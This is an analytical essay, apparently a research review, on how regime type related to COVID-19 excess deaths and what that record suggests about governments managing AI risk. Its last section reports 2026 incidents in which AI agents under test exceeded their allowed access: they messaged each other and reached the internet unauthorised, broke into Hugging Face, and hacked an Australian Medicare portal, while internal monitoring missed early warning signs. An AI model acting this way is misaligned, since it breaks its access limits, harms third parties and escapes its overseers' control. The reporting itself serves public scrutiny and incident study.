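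*Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* attributes the early results to three errors. Researchers relied on official death counts, did not properly adjust for age, and used highly skewed data in which a few extreme countries could dominate the results. The first error is particularly damaging to the index because better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more completely, as Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. A country that had invested in laboratories could therefore appear to do worse than one that had not. One of the paper's authors works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that helped create the index, so independent confirmation would be useful.

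*Flawed data* then used age-adjusted excess deaths to analyze 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately. Outside the islands, a score ten points higher on the index predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000, about a seventh of the average there, but the index did not predict mortality on islands. The paper's separate model of democracy implied a larger benefit outside the islands, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

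This partly vindicates the index, but it does not prove that emergency plans matter more than trust. The index's "risk environment" category, which covers the quality of government, social cohesion and trust, best predicted lower mortality. The index thus includes much of what critics of preparedness had proposed as the real explanation. Its success is therefore better evidence for the value of capable government and social trust in general than for the value of any particular laboratory or stockpile.

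### Capacity in African countries

Africa is a difficult test for any theory based on preparedness. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* (Maruta and Moyo, 2022) reports that 42 African countries averaged only 32 percent on the preparedness index and 40 percent on the WHO's evaluation. Yet most reported few deaths in the first months.

In *Party capacity, state capacity, and pandemic governance*, Li and Wang (2026) examined why some of 52 African countries had reported fewer deaths than others by 31 May 2020. They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that tend to produce an outcome, rather than estimate the average effect of each condition. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on how fully it met each condition, such as having a strong ruling party.

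Li and Wang scored parties on local offices, active local branches and ties to social organizations, and used the lowest of the three scores as their measure of party strength. They reasoned that a party with offices everywhere but no links to society cannot mobilize people in an emergency. They also measured administrative quality, control of territory, the number of doctors, and the risk of transmission from tourism and crowded informal settlements.

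Three combinations of conditions led to low reported deaths. In the first, a strong ruling party led the response where the risk of transmission was high. In the second, capable administration made up for weak healthcare, and in the third, firm control of territory did. Strong parties helped only in some circumstances. The finding is useful because it separates kinds of capacity that a government may not have together, such as the ability to close roads and the ability to run a hospital.

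However, the outcome measure is very weak. Li and Wang cite research suggesting there may have been up to 100 infections for every confirmed one, and warn that low reported mortality does not directly measure good government. For example, Tanzania had stopped publishing figures a month before the study's cutoff, so its low official death count looks like success. Knutsen and Kolvani report that by September 2021, *The Economist*'s model put the country's excess deaths at more than 1,000 times the official toll.

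Weak records probably undermine the finding about control of territory the most. A government with few doctors and a strong army may enforce a lockdown well, but it may also miss deaths that occur at home and discourage people from reporting them. Better administration should lead to more complete counts, so the link between good administration and low reported deaths is somewhat more convincing. Africa's median age of 19.7 also kept deaths down across the continent, and by May the virus had hardly reached some countries. The study did not include regime type among its conditions, so it cannot settle whether democratic governments used their capacity better.

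### Income inequality

Inequality is another possible explanation, and it applies to both democracies and autocracies. In the preprint that compared islands with other countries, greater inequality was associated with more deaths in the non-island countries. *Flawed data* suggests that more equal societies may find it easier to act together and protect vulnerable people. Poorer people also tend to live in more crowded homes, where a stay-at-home order protects them less.

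Equality was not enough by itself. Belarus has one of the lowest Gini coefficients in the world, but its president dismissed the virus. Knutsen and Kolvani cite an analysis of hacked government records which suggests that the country's excess deaths in the first year were about 14 times its official toll. Inequality is also hard to separate from trust, because people in unequal countries tend to trust one another less. If inequality raises deaths partly by eroding trust, treating the two as competing explanations will understate inequality's effect.

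### Did democracy build the capable states?

Controlling for state capacity may hide part of democracy's effect. Suppose that pressure from voters saves 40 lives per 100,000 by making leaders choose better policies, and another 60 by making them build a competent health service. A regression that compares only countries with equally competent health services will find an effect of 40 instead of 100. It would show that capacity matters, but it would be wrong to conclude that democracy has little effect on deaths.

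Knutsen and Kolvani left vaccination rates and pandemic policies out of their models because regime type may have influenced both. As a further precaution, they measured most of their other controls about five years before democracy and capacity. But they could not avoid the same problem with capacity, which regime type may also have influenced. Without controls, democracy has a slight negative correlation with excess deaths (−0.11). When capacity is the only control, the most democratic countries have an estimated 77 more excess deaths per 100,000 than the least democratic, though the estimate is not statistically significant. If elections produce good administration, controlling for capacity removes part of democracy's benefit.

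Many countries had capable states before they became democracies. Prussia and Japan had professional bureaucracies long before they had governments answerable to all adult citizens, and South Korea and Taiwan built much of their bureaucracies under authoritarian rule before democratizing in the late 1980s and 1990s. The political scientists Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya call this sequence "state first, then democracy". In such countries, leaving capacity out of the comparison would give democracy credit for institutions that autocrats built.

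However, an old bureaucracy is not automatically prepared for a new virus. South Korea and Taiwan were already democracies when they drew lessons from MERS and SARS, respectively. Their authoritarian past may explain why they had capable officials, but elected governments gave those officials the tools they used in 2020.

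## How far the comparison supports causal claims

Regressions can show that democracies had fewer excess deaths than autocracies of similar wealth. To say that democracy caused the difference, researchers need good reason to think that the same countries would have had different death rates under another regime. Randomized trials provide that reason by assigning treatments at random. Researchers can't assign regimes to countries, so they have to look for a natural experiment, in which events outside anyone's control approximate random assignment.

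### What a natural experiment requires

The classic example of a natural experiment is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets. The first drew water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, while the second had moved its intake upstream. Both served rich and poor households, most of which had no say in which company supplied them. The first company's customers died of cholera at several times the rate of the second company's customers, and dirty water was the only plausible reason.

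The comparison only partly supports causal claims. The virus reached every country except China from abroad, at a time the government had not chosen. Using democracy scores from 2019, before the pandemic, also rules out reverse causation. But countries became democracies or autocracies through centuries of conquest, trade and revolution, which also shaped their wealth, age structure and links with the rest of the world.

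### Why comparisons between regimes can mislead

Countries' COVID-19 deaths can differ for reasons unrelated to government. In Cassan and Van Steenvoort's data, an early gap between democracies and autocracies opened within 25 to 50 days of the first cases, but differences such as age and income account for nearly all of it. Timing also mattered. New Zealand confirmed its first case on 28 February 2020, in late summer and a week after Italy had discovered its outbreak in Lombardy, so its government had a warning that Italy's did not.

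Errors in the death count are a bigger problem when they are larger in more autocratic countries, because they don't cancel out across many countries as random errors mostly would. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each lose 200 people per 100,000, but the democracy records 90 percent of the deaths and the autocracy 40 percent. The official rates are then 180 and 80, and the democracy appears to have done more than twice as badly.

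Countries also influence one another. Governments copied their neighbors' restrictions in March 2020, and infections crossed borders. *Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (2021) found marked geographic clustering in excess deaths and concluded that the effect of a political system is hard to separate from that of its region. If n countries fall into regions of m countries each, and r is the correlation within a region, the number of independent observations is roughly:

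n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5 within regions of eight, 80 countries provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones. This is the worst case, in which neighbors also share a regime type, but it helps explain why results in this field change so easily. In the same paper, countries rated more democratic by the Economist Intelligence Unit's index had slightly fewer excess deaths (p = 0.043), but Polity's scores showed no relationship with excess deaths.

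The evidence from islands is even more limited. Only three of the 137 countries in Cassan and Van Steenvoort's data are islands with a Polity score below zero: Bahrain, Cuba and Singapore. They have little else in common, so they provide little evidence about how autocracy works on an island.

Countries with the same type of regime also had very different outcomes. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers 34 countries with good weekly death records, nearly all of them democracies. From 2020 to 2022, New Zealand had 21 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected and Bulgaria had 1,070 more. That gap is about eight times the difference that Jain and colleagues' estimate implies between a closed autocracy and a strong democracy. Bulgaria's older population does not explain the gap, since the excess among people aged 65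 to 74 up to 2024 was 2,384 per 100,000 in Bulgaria and about zero in New Zealand.

The choice of end date can change which country appears to have done better, even in a comparison of two similar democracies. Sweden took a relaxed approach in 2020, while Norway's was stricter.

| Period | Sweden, excess deaths per 100,000 | Norway, excess deaths per 100,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 73 | −9 | 82 |
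| 2020–2022 | 131 | 82 | 49 |
| 2020–2024 | 169 | 152 | 17 |

By the end of 2024, the two countries' margins of error overlapped. A researcher using data through 2020 would have found a large benefit from Norway's approach, but one using data through 2024 might have found none. As with China's reopening, the result depends heavily on the cutoff date.

### Which controls answer which question

Each extra control changes the question researchers are asking, though they often treat controls as a safeguard. A simple causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another, makes this easier to see.

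- Democracy → strategy → deaths. Voters may push a government to act sooner, or punish it for closing schools.
- Democracy → capacity → deaths. Elected governments may build better health services, which save lives under any strategy.
- Capacity → strategy. Only a capable state can trace contacts or run a quarantine system.
- Geography → strategy, and geography → deaths. An island can close its border more easily, and fewer infected travelers may reach it even if it doesn't.
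- Geography → democracy. Climate and disease influenced where Europeans settled, and so which institutions many former colonies inherited.

Geography influences both democracy and deaths, so a fair comparison has to adjust for it. Democracy affects deaths partly through capacity and strategy, so adjusting for them removes part of the effect.

| Controls | What the estimate for democracy measures |
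|---|---|
| None | The difference between regimes, whatever its cause |
| Geography | The total effect of democracy, if no other common cause is missing |
| Geography and capacity | The effect of democracy among equally capable states |
| Geography, capacity and strategy | Whatever is left, such as how well people comply |

If the outcome is official deaths, every row also includes the effect of democracy on honest counting.

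The diagram is a simplification. Where a capable state came before democracy, as in Prussia, the arrow between them should point the other way, and capacity belongs among the controls. Even age is ambiguous. Cassan and Van Steenvoort point out that democracies may have older populations partly because they are better at preventing other deaths. They also treat income and health care as fixed in 2020, but describe both as long-run results of the regime. Economists have a similar dispute about whether democracy helps growth. According to The Loop's *Playing the long game*, studies that find no benefit tend to control for factors through which democracy affects growth, such as wider access to education.

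Controlling for strategy can also create bias. Suppose democracies impose a strict lockdown only when hospitals are close to collapse, while autocracies do so at the first sign of an outbreak. A democracy and an autocracy that both score 70 on the stringency index then face very different outbreaks. Comparing them would make democracy appear to cause more deaths, although the regimes differ only in how readily they restrict people. Cassan and Van Steenvoort's finding that stringency hardly affected the gap between regimes is therefore fairly weak evidence against the idea that autocracies contained the virus better.

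### Did democracy cause more deaths?

Narita and Sudo's *Curse of Democracy* (2021) is the most ambitious attempt to get around these problems, and it concludes that democracy caused more COVID-19 deaths in 2020. The two economists used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that made some countries more democratic but has no other connection with the outcome. They took five sets of instruments from earlier research on institutions and growth:

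- how many European soldiers, bishops and sailors died in each colony between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, since Europeans settled where they could survive and set up institutions there that limited rulers' power
- population density in the 1500s, because sparsely populated land attracted settlers
- whether a former colony's legal system is British or continental European
- the share of people whose mother tongue is English or another major Western European language
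- which crops and minerals a country produces, since some of them encouraged slave labor and others family farms.

The method first predicts each country's democracy score from the instrument, then checks whether countries with higher predicted scores had more deaths. With one instrument and no other controls, this amounts to a division:

effect of democracy = difference in deaths linked to the instrument ÷ difference in democracy linked to the instrument

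Former colonies with British law score about 2 standard deviations higher on democracy than those with continental law, according to the later version of Narita's paper. One standard deviation is roughly the difference in score between Mexico and Denmark. If the British-law group had 40 more deaths per 100,000, the estimated effect would be 20 more deaths per 100,000 for each standard deviation of democracy. This estimate is correct only if British rule affected deaths only through democracy. If closer air links with London caused 10 of the 40 deaths, the correct estimate would be 15.

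Narita and Sudo's result depends on how governments counted COVID-19 deaths, and the instruments don't correct errors in that count. If democracy makes governments count honestly, even a perfect instrument will show that democracy increases official deaths. That estimate would be correct for official deaths even if democracy caused no additional people to die.

*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2025), a revision under Narita's name alone, instead uses *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths for 2020 to 2022. Its median estimate is 22.4 more deaths per 100,000 people for each standard deviation increase in democracy, with a standard error of 8. This seems to be a yearly average, since the paper's figure for Bulgaria is about a third of Chen and colleagues' three-year total. If so, the three-year estimate would be about 67.

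The new data only partly remove the most serious objection, because *The Economist*'s model uses measures of democracy to fill in missing death records. The data also stop on 31 December 2022, in the middle of China's reopening wave.

The instruments remain the weak point. Narita concedes that none is ideal but argues that their biases should point in different directions, so agreement among them is reassuring. He makes that case for economic growth, where a history of tropical disease might hold a country back and a dense population might help it. The argument is less convincing for a pandemic, because the places where Europeans settled now tend to have older populations and closer travel links with Europe, and both would raise deaths whatever the regime. Narita controls for median age in some versions of the analysis, but not for travel or state capacity. The instruments for growth mostly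 pass a statistical test of whether they give consistent estimates, but instruments that share a bias would also pass.

Narita also weights countries by the size of their economies, which is defensible for a study of growth but odd for one of deaths. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the total weight in his full dataset and counts roughly 390 times as much as Slovenia. Giving so much weight to a democracy that had a bad pandemic may largely explain why he finds harm where Jain and colleagues, and others, found a benefit. He reports that the growth results change little under other weights.

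He attributes the deaths to democracies starting with weaker and narrower restrictions, rather than acting more slowly. When countries confirmed their tenth case, the share of 13 policy areas with restrictions was 9.3 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in democracy. But countries that reached ten cases in February 2020 did so before most governments had closed anything, whereas by late March half the world was locking down. The measure may therefore reflect when the virus arrived, or how soon a country began testing. Cassan and Van Steenvoort found no significant difference in arrival dates between regimes, but only after adjusting for income, region and other characteristics.

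Together, these problems make the estimate weak evidence that democracy led to more deaths. It is more useful as a reason for caution about the opposite claim, that democracy saved lives, because the studies supporting that claim have no better way of ruling out hidden causes.

### What a death count leaves out

Excess mortality does not measure the burden of restrictions or lost schooling. China and Taiwan both reported very few deaths in 2020, but Wuhan's residents spent 76 days under lockdown and Taiwan had no lockdown. Uganda, which is not a democracy, did not fully reopen its schools until January 2022, nearly two years after closing them, while Sweden kept most schools for younger children open. If the harm to Ugandan pupils can be measured at all, it will be in their earnings decades from now.

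Narita also used a broader measure, surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. He estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy reduced annual growth in life satisfaction by 1.6 percentage points between 2020 and 2022. The estimate depends on the same doubtful instrumental variables, and people in an autocracy may hesitate to tell an interviewer that their lives are bad.

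Later deaths are easier to measure. Some critics of lockdowns argued that the virus mostly killed people who would soon have died anyway. If so, deaths should have fallen below normal once the pandemic ended. Chen and colleagues tested this by projecting the trend of 2015 to 2019 forward to 2024 and calculating:

displacement = deaths below trend in 2023–24 ÷ deaths above trend in 2020–22

Latvia had 540 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the pandemic and 114 fewer than expected in the next two years, a shortfall equal to 21 percent of the excess. The shortfall was also 21 percent in Poland and was 10 percent in Greece. None of the other 31 countries had a statistically significant shortfall. In most places, then, the pandemic's victims would otherwise have lived at least a few more years.

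Many countries continued to have more deaths than expected. In 2024 the United States was back on its old trend, but France was still 11 deaths per 100,000 above its trend and Lithuania was 115 above. Some of this excess may be damage from the pandemic, such as lasting illness or strained hospitals. Some may arise because the baseline assumes that death rates would keep falling at their earlier pace. Australia's had been falling by about 2 percent a year, so its projection for 2024 is roughly 10 percent below the 2019 level. If slower medical progress had halved the yearly decline, deaths would be about 5 percent above the projection even without a pandemic.

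Nobody can yet say whether democracies or autocracies recovered better. China, Vietnam and Singapore are missing from the study, which needed weekly records broken down by age.

### Designs that could do better

Comparisons within a country avoid many of these problems, because the regions share a national government, a currency and usually a system for counting deaths. The study of Bolsonaro's speeches compared the change in his strongholds with the change elsewhere:

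effect = (after − before in strongholds) − (after − before elsewhere)

The comparison removes the effects of anything that differs permanently between the two groups, such as age or climate, and of anything that affects both groups equally on the same day. But it addresses a narrower question, because every Brazilian municipality was in the same democracy. The result concerns what a leader says, not how he came to power. Russia's regions come a little closer to a comparison of political systems, since some have a stronger opposition than others, but none of them is a democracy.

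Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021, and a severe wave of COVID-19 followed that summer. A change of regime during the pandemic could help isolate the effect of regime type, but the Delta variant arrived in the same months, and testing collapsed after health workers went on strike against the junta. The coup probably caused many deaths, though its effect cannot be separated from the variant's in the data.

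Comparing districts on either side of a border might be more promising. Eastern Poland and western Belarus have similar weather but very different governments. Researchers could compare deaths by age there before and after March 2020, if Belarus released complete local records.

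## Which pandemic findings carry over to AI risk

Several writers have used COVID-19 to predict which governments will handle artificial intelligence (AI) safely. They worry about AI systems that help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and about systems that escape their developers' control. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Epidemics and AI dangers both grow quickly and cross borders.
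2. Delay and concealment make both much worse.
3. Democracies and autocracies differ in how much they delay and conceal.
4. A regime's record in the pandemic therefore predicts its record on AI.

In Stanford Engineering's November 2025 podcast *The future of emerging technologies*, former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice said that China would hide AI accidents and lie about them, as it had with COVID-19. She said she would rather such accidents happened in a democracy, where congressional hearings and investigative reporters could expose them.

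The pandemic supports the claim that democracies and autocracies differ in how much they conceal, but gives little support to the claim that they differ in how long they delay, since neither generally restricted contact sooner. In a talk published by the Sinica Podcast (2025), which he hosts, Kaiser Kuo complained that American reporting attributed every turn of China's pandemic to authoritarian rule: the early cover-up, the impressive containment, the refusal to give up zero-COVID, and the policy's sudden end. Kuo grants that some of these explanations had merit. But a theory that fits both success and failure cannot predict what China will do about AI. A useful prediction has to name a specific mechanism and show that it would work the same way for AI.

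### How fast the danger grows

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when few people were worried about a virus that changed the world within about three weeks. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation and slow purchasing decisions. This is a fair objection to forecasts about offices and jobs, but someone who steals an AI model can use it without any purchasing decision.

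In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy gradually. Under the definition she uses, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This is much slower than the growth of an epidemic. During a delay of t days, a quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). Infections that double every three days therefore multiply by about 1,000 in 30 days, while output grows by 6 percent if it doubles every year and by 1.4 percent if it doubles every four years.

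The danger from AI may jump when a model gains a new ability, so economic output is a poor measure of it. Still, for most of a slow takeoff, the few weeks that a parliament or court adds to a decision would matter much less than they did in March 2020. It would matter more whether governments act while people still dispute the danger.

Krakovna's main argument is that a slow takeoff offers chances to learn from experience, heed warnings and agree on the problem in time, but most institutions wasted the same chances in the pandemic. Western countries had at least a month's notice but failed to stock up on protective equipment or tests. As late as March 2020, many people called the virus "overblown". She therefore doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve. Krakovna calls her post fairly speculative, and Taiwan and Vietnam did act on their warning.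 But the Western countries' failure to use that month undermines Rice's confidence in openness.

### Comparing the two risks

| Property | COVID-19 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Infections doubled every few days | Abilities build up over years, but copies of a model can spread within hours |
| Visibility of harm | Sick people went to hospitals | Only specialized tests may reveal a dangerous ability |
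| Who has the first evidence | Many hospitals and laboratories | A few companies |
| Who must comply | Almost everybody | A few developers and data centers, unless a model is public |
| Late response | Expensive but still useful | May fail once copies are out of the developer's hands |
| Measure of failure | Excess mortality | No equivalent |

The evidence on household compliance carries over poorly to AI risk. Frey and colleagues found that restrictions reduced movement less in autocracies, which matters when millions of families have to stay at home. To stop a company from training a dangerous model, a government needs the cooperation of only a few developers and data centers, which either kind of regime can inspect. More people would have to comply if a developer published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with powerful enough computers could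 then run it. The technology writer Dan Wang notes in *2025 letter* that Chinese models with published weights have found customers abroad. Even then, data on visits to shops and stations would be little help in predicting who would obey a ban on running software.

The democratic advantage on islands does not transfer well either. Islands can turn back planes more easily than other countries can, but they are no better at keeping out software. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) cites the advantage as evidence that democracy helps societies withstand global catastrophes. The review covers nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and large cyberattacks as well as pandemics, but not AI as a hazard of its own.

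Even late responses saved many lives in the pandemic, including vaccination, which began a year after the first outbreak. A company can likewise switch off an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. In 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, an independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Governments cannot count on such an easy remedy for a dangerous AI system.

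It would also be hard to tell afterwards which governments had managed AI risk well. Excess mortality is measured against deaths in a normal year, and AI accidents have no comparable baseline. Countries suffered many of the consequences of their own pandemic failures, while an AI accident at an American or Chinese company could hurt people anywhere. Death rates show how well governments protected their own people. For AI, it may be more relevant how they treated foreigners, who cannot vote out a government that puts them at risk. During the pandemic, rich democracies bought up much of the early vaccine supply.

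### Hidden evidence

The evidence on suppressed bad news carries over better. Wuhan's officials silenced doctors, but too many people knew about the outbreak for it to stay secret. The first evidence of a dangerous AI system might be a test result that only a few employees have seen. Rice's host, Russ Altman, observed that four or five companies hold most of the power in AI. Hiding such evidence should therefore be easier than hiding the outbreak was, in democracies and autocracies alike.

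In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the think tank CNAS argue that AI accidents are most likely in China. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, they point out that Chinese authorities harassed or detained people who warned about COVID-19, SARS and, in the 1990s, HIV-contaminated blood. They also accuse the state of "disaster amnesia", or suppressing discussion of past disasters so that people do not learn from them.

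Drexel and Kelley's point about whistleblowers is convincing, because an engineer who expects to lose his freedom for speaking up has a strong reason to keep quiet. Their claim about amnesia is weaker, because China built its electronic disease reporting system in response to SARS, even though the system did not prevent a second cover-up. They also list only Chinese failures, which cannot establish how often democracies conceal things.

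American companies also have problems with candor. Wang, who has lived in both Beijing and San Francisco, describes a "soft Leninism" in Silicon Valley, where investors dislike dissent and people conform when the political mood changes. An American employee can still resign and talk to a reporter or a senator, which gives the United States an advantage. But Congress can hold a hearing only after someone outside the company learns of the problem. Rice argues for light regulation because democracies are open, but requiring companies to report dangerous test results would strengthen that openness.

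*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the International Health Regulations as a precedent because they require governments to pass on warnings within a fixed time. China's conduct showed the weakness of relying on deadlines, since the WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak through other sources, not a formal notification. An AI agency would have fewer such sources, so it would need inspectors or protected whistleblowers as well as deadlines.

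Doctors in Wuhan could recognize pneumonia in their patients with existing methods, but even an honest AI company has to know which early signs suggest that people are losing control of an AI system. IST's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method for detecting these signs, based on the practice of intelligence agencies. IST, an American security think tank, presented its work at forums in Shanghai and Beijing.

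### Leaders' prestige and officials' targets

China was slow to abandon zero-COVID partly because Xi Jinping had made the policy his own. A leader who has promised to win a technological race would find it similarly hard to change course after learning that the country's best AI system was unsafe. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Rice also describes AI as a race that the United States must win, so the problem is not limited to China. American voters can replace a leader who refuses to change course, but an election may come too late.

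The incentives of Chinese officials are a more specific reason for concern. During zero-COVID, vaccinating old people counted for little in officials' careers, and they neglected it. Wang reports that Beijing has set targets for deploying AI throughout society. If officials' careers depend on those targets and there are none for safety, they will probably neglect safety too. Li Qiang, who ran Shanghai during its disastrous lockdown, became China's premier the following year. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, treats his career as a lesson in how Xi weighs loyalty against competence.

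### Learning from smaller disasters

Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam had all learned from SARS or MERS, which is one of the better explanations of their early success against COVID-19. No government has a similar head start on AI, because none has lived through an AI catastrophe, and the AI incidents of 2026 were warnings at most.

Krakovna writes that countries failed to apply the lessons of SARS to a virus with different properties. That is true of much of the West, but South Korea's fast approval of tests was useful against a new virus. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the country's preparations did not anticipate people spreading the coronavirus without symptoms. The paper recommends working out which abilities a government would need in many possible crises,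 instead of trying to predict the likeliest one. It finds that nobody has done this systematically for AI.

In a later addendum, Krakovna saw some improvement with practice, because governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. She hoped they might learn in the same way from disasters involving less advanced AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, however, argues that learning by doing becomes harder as potential disasters get worse and leave less time to respond. Governments can learn a great deal from small disasters, as South Korea did from MERS, but a small AI disaster may not come before a large one.

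*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) recommends South Korea's flexible pandemic response as a model for AI, while accepting that the two subjects differ. South Korea could adjust its rules because tests quickly showed where infections were rising. The paper raises the objection that some catastrophic AI risks, by contrast, may stay invisible until it is too late to adjust.

### Whether a crisis would bring cooperation

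Chatham House compares crises to find out when they lead to lasting governance, rather than which regimes cope best. It credits the strong response to the 2008 financial crisis to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies; central banks and other institutions already existed; experts understood the cause; and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. Chatham House calls COVID-19 "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid". The pandemic was just as urgent, but governments fought over its origin, politicized expertise and competed for vaccines, and the WHO could not enforce its rules.

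That verdict is slightly too harsh, because WHO members did modestly strengthen the International Health Regulations. Three cases, including WannaCry, are also too few to prove that these four conditions are decisive, and Chatham House concedes that people still dispute how well the 2008 response worked. Still, its analysis plausibly suggests that an AI disaster would resemble the dispute over Wuhan more than the bank failures of 2008. The disaster would probably have an identifiable developer in the United States or China, so each country could easily blame the other.

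### Two countries instead of 160

Companies in the United States and China develop most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Wang judges that China is behind, "but not by years". Old assumptions about the limitations of autocracies are a poor reason to dismiss China. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) reports that China is believed to have built some of the world's most powerful supercomputers with its own chips, despite American export controls.

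An average over 160 countries is a poor guide to the United States and China, because most comparisons, including Landman and Smallman-Raynor's, give every country equal weight. It would have been misleading about them even in the pandemic, since several studies associate democracy with fewer excess deaths, but the United States had a much higher death rate than China, even after China's reopening wave.

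Those death rates also don't show that China will handle AI better. The closed borders, mass testing and neighborhood lockdowns behind China's early success have no close counterpart in AI. With only two countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of regime type from the effects of their companies, leaders or rivalry. Each government's treatment of AI warnings is much better evidence of how it will manage the risk than the pandemic record of countries with similar democracy scores.

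### The case for central control

Central control is a more plausible response to AI risk than it was to the virus. A government that controls a few data centers could halt dangerous work almost overnight, and an autocrat could give the order without winning a vote or a lawsuit. China showed its power over large technology companies in a crackdown between 2020 and 2022. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development, which would be central control without autocracy. It leaves open what emergency plan AI companies and the American government should follow.

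The best reply is legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that China's recent AI rules offer the public little protection. According to the University of Cologne's summary, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, the Chinese government regulates AI but is also an investor, supplier and customer. It therefore has little commitment to strict rules, and a weak economy and American chip controls have reduced its incentive further. While the whole state promotes AI, top policymakers may not see the full harm until it is too late to reverse, a sequence similar to the response in Wuhan.

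In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes how Chinese regulators repeatedly loosen and then tighten their policies. If an AI danger built up during a loose period, even a severe crackdown might come too late. But she also finds that China controls information strictly, so Beijing might act faster than Washington if AI threatened the party's hold on power and not only public safety.

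Democracies can also centralize authority when they need to. In 2008 the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve used extraordinary powers to stabilize the banks, while Congress and the press could still criticize them. An autocracy would find it harder to add open criticism to its centralized authority, because officials and engineers would have to believe they could safely report bad news.

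## How democracies and China have reported and acted on AI incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. This and several other incidents in 2026 provide a first test of Rice's claim that democracies expose AI accidents while China hides them. The test is weak because the best-documented cases all involve American companies.

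### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. After an outage on 4 July, the security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

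Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected this to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July in a statement that does not mention notifying any government.

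OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, but had missed the significance of what its staff saw in May. Early warnings stalled in Wuhan too, but officials there deliberately suppressed the news. OpenAI's failure looks more like poor internal communication, although outsiders have had little chance to check.

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs of May. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation, and members of Congress have demanded records with little success.

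### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. By 12 August OpenAI had recorded the breach during a review of old test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

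Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and criticized OpenAI's delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI waited 29 days to tell the Australian government, which then took another 14 to tell the public. Officials needed part of that time to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. But the messages also show that a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Elected governments also like to control when bad news comes out, but an Australian senator could ask for the messages, and the government released them in November.

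OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Many governments also waited for more certainty in February 2020. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Parliament and the press could expose the company's delay, but they probably could not have discovered the breach themselves.

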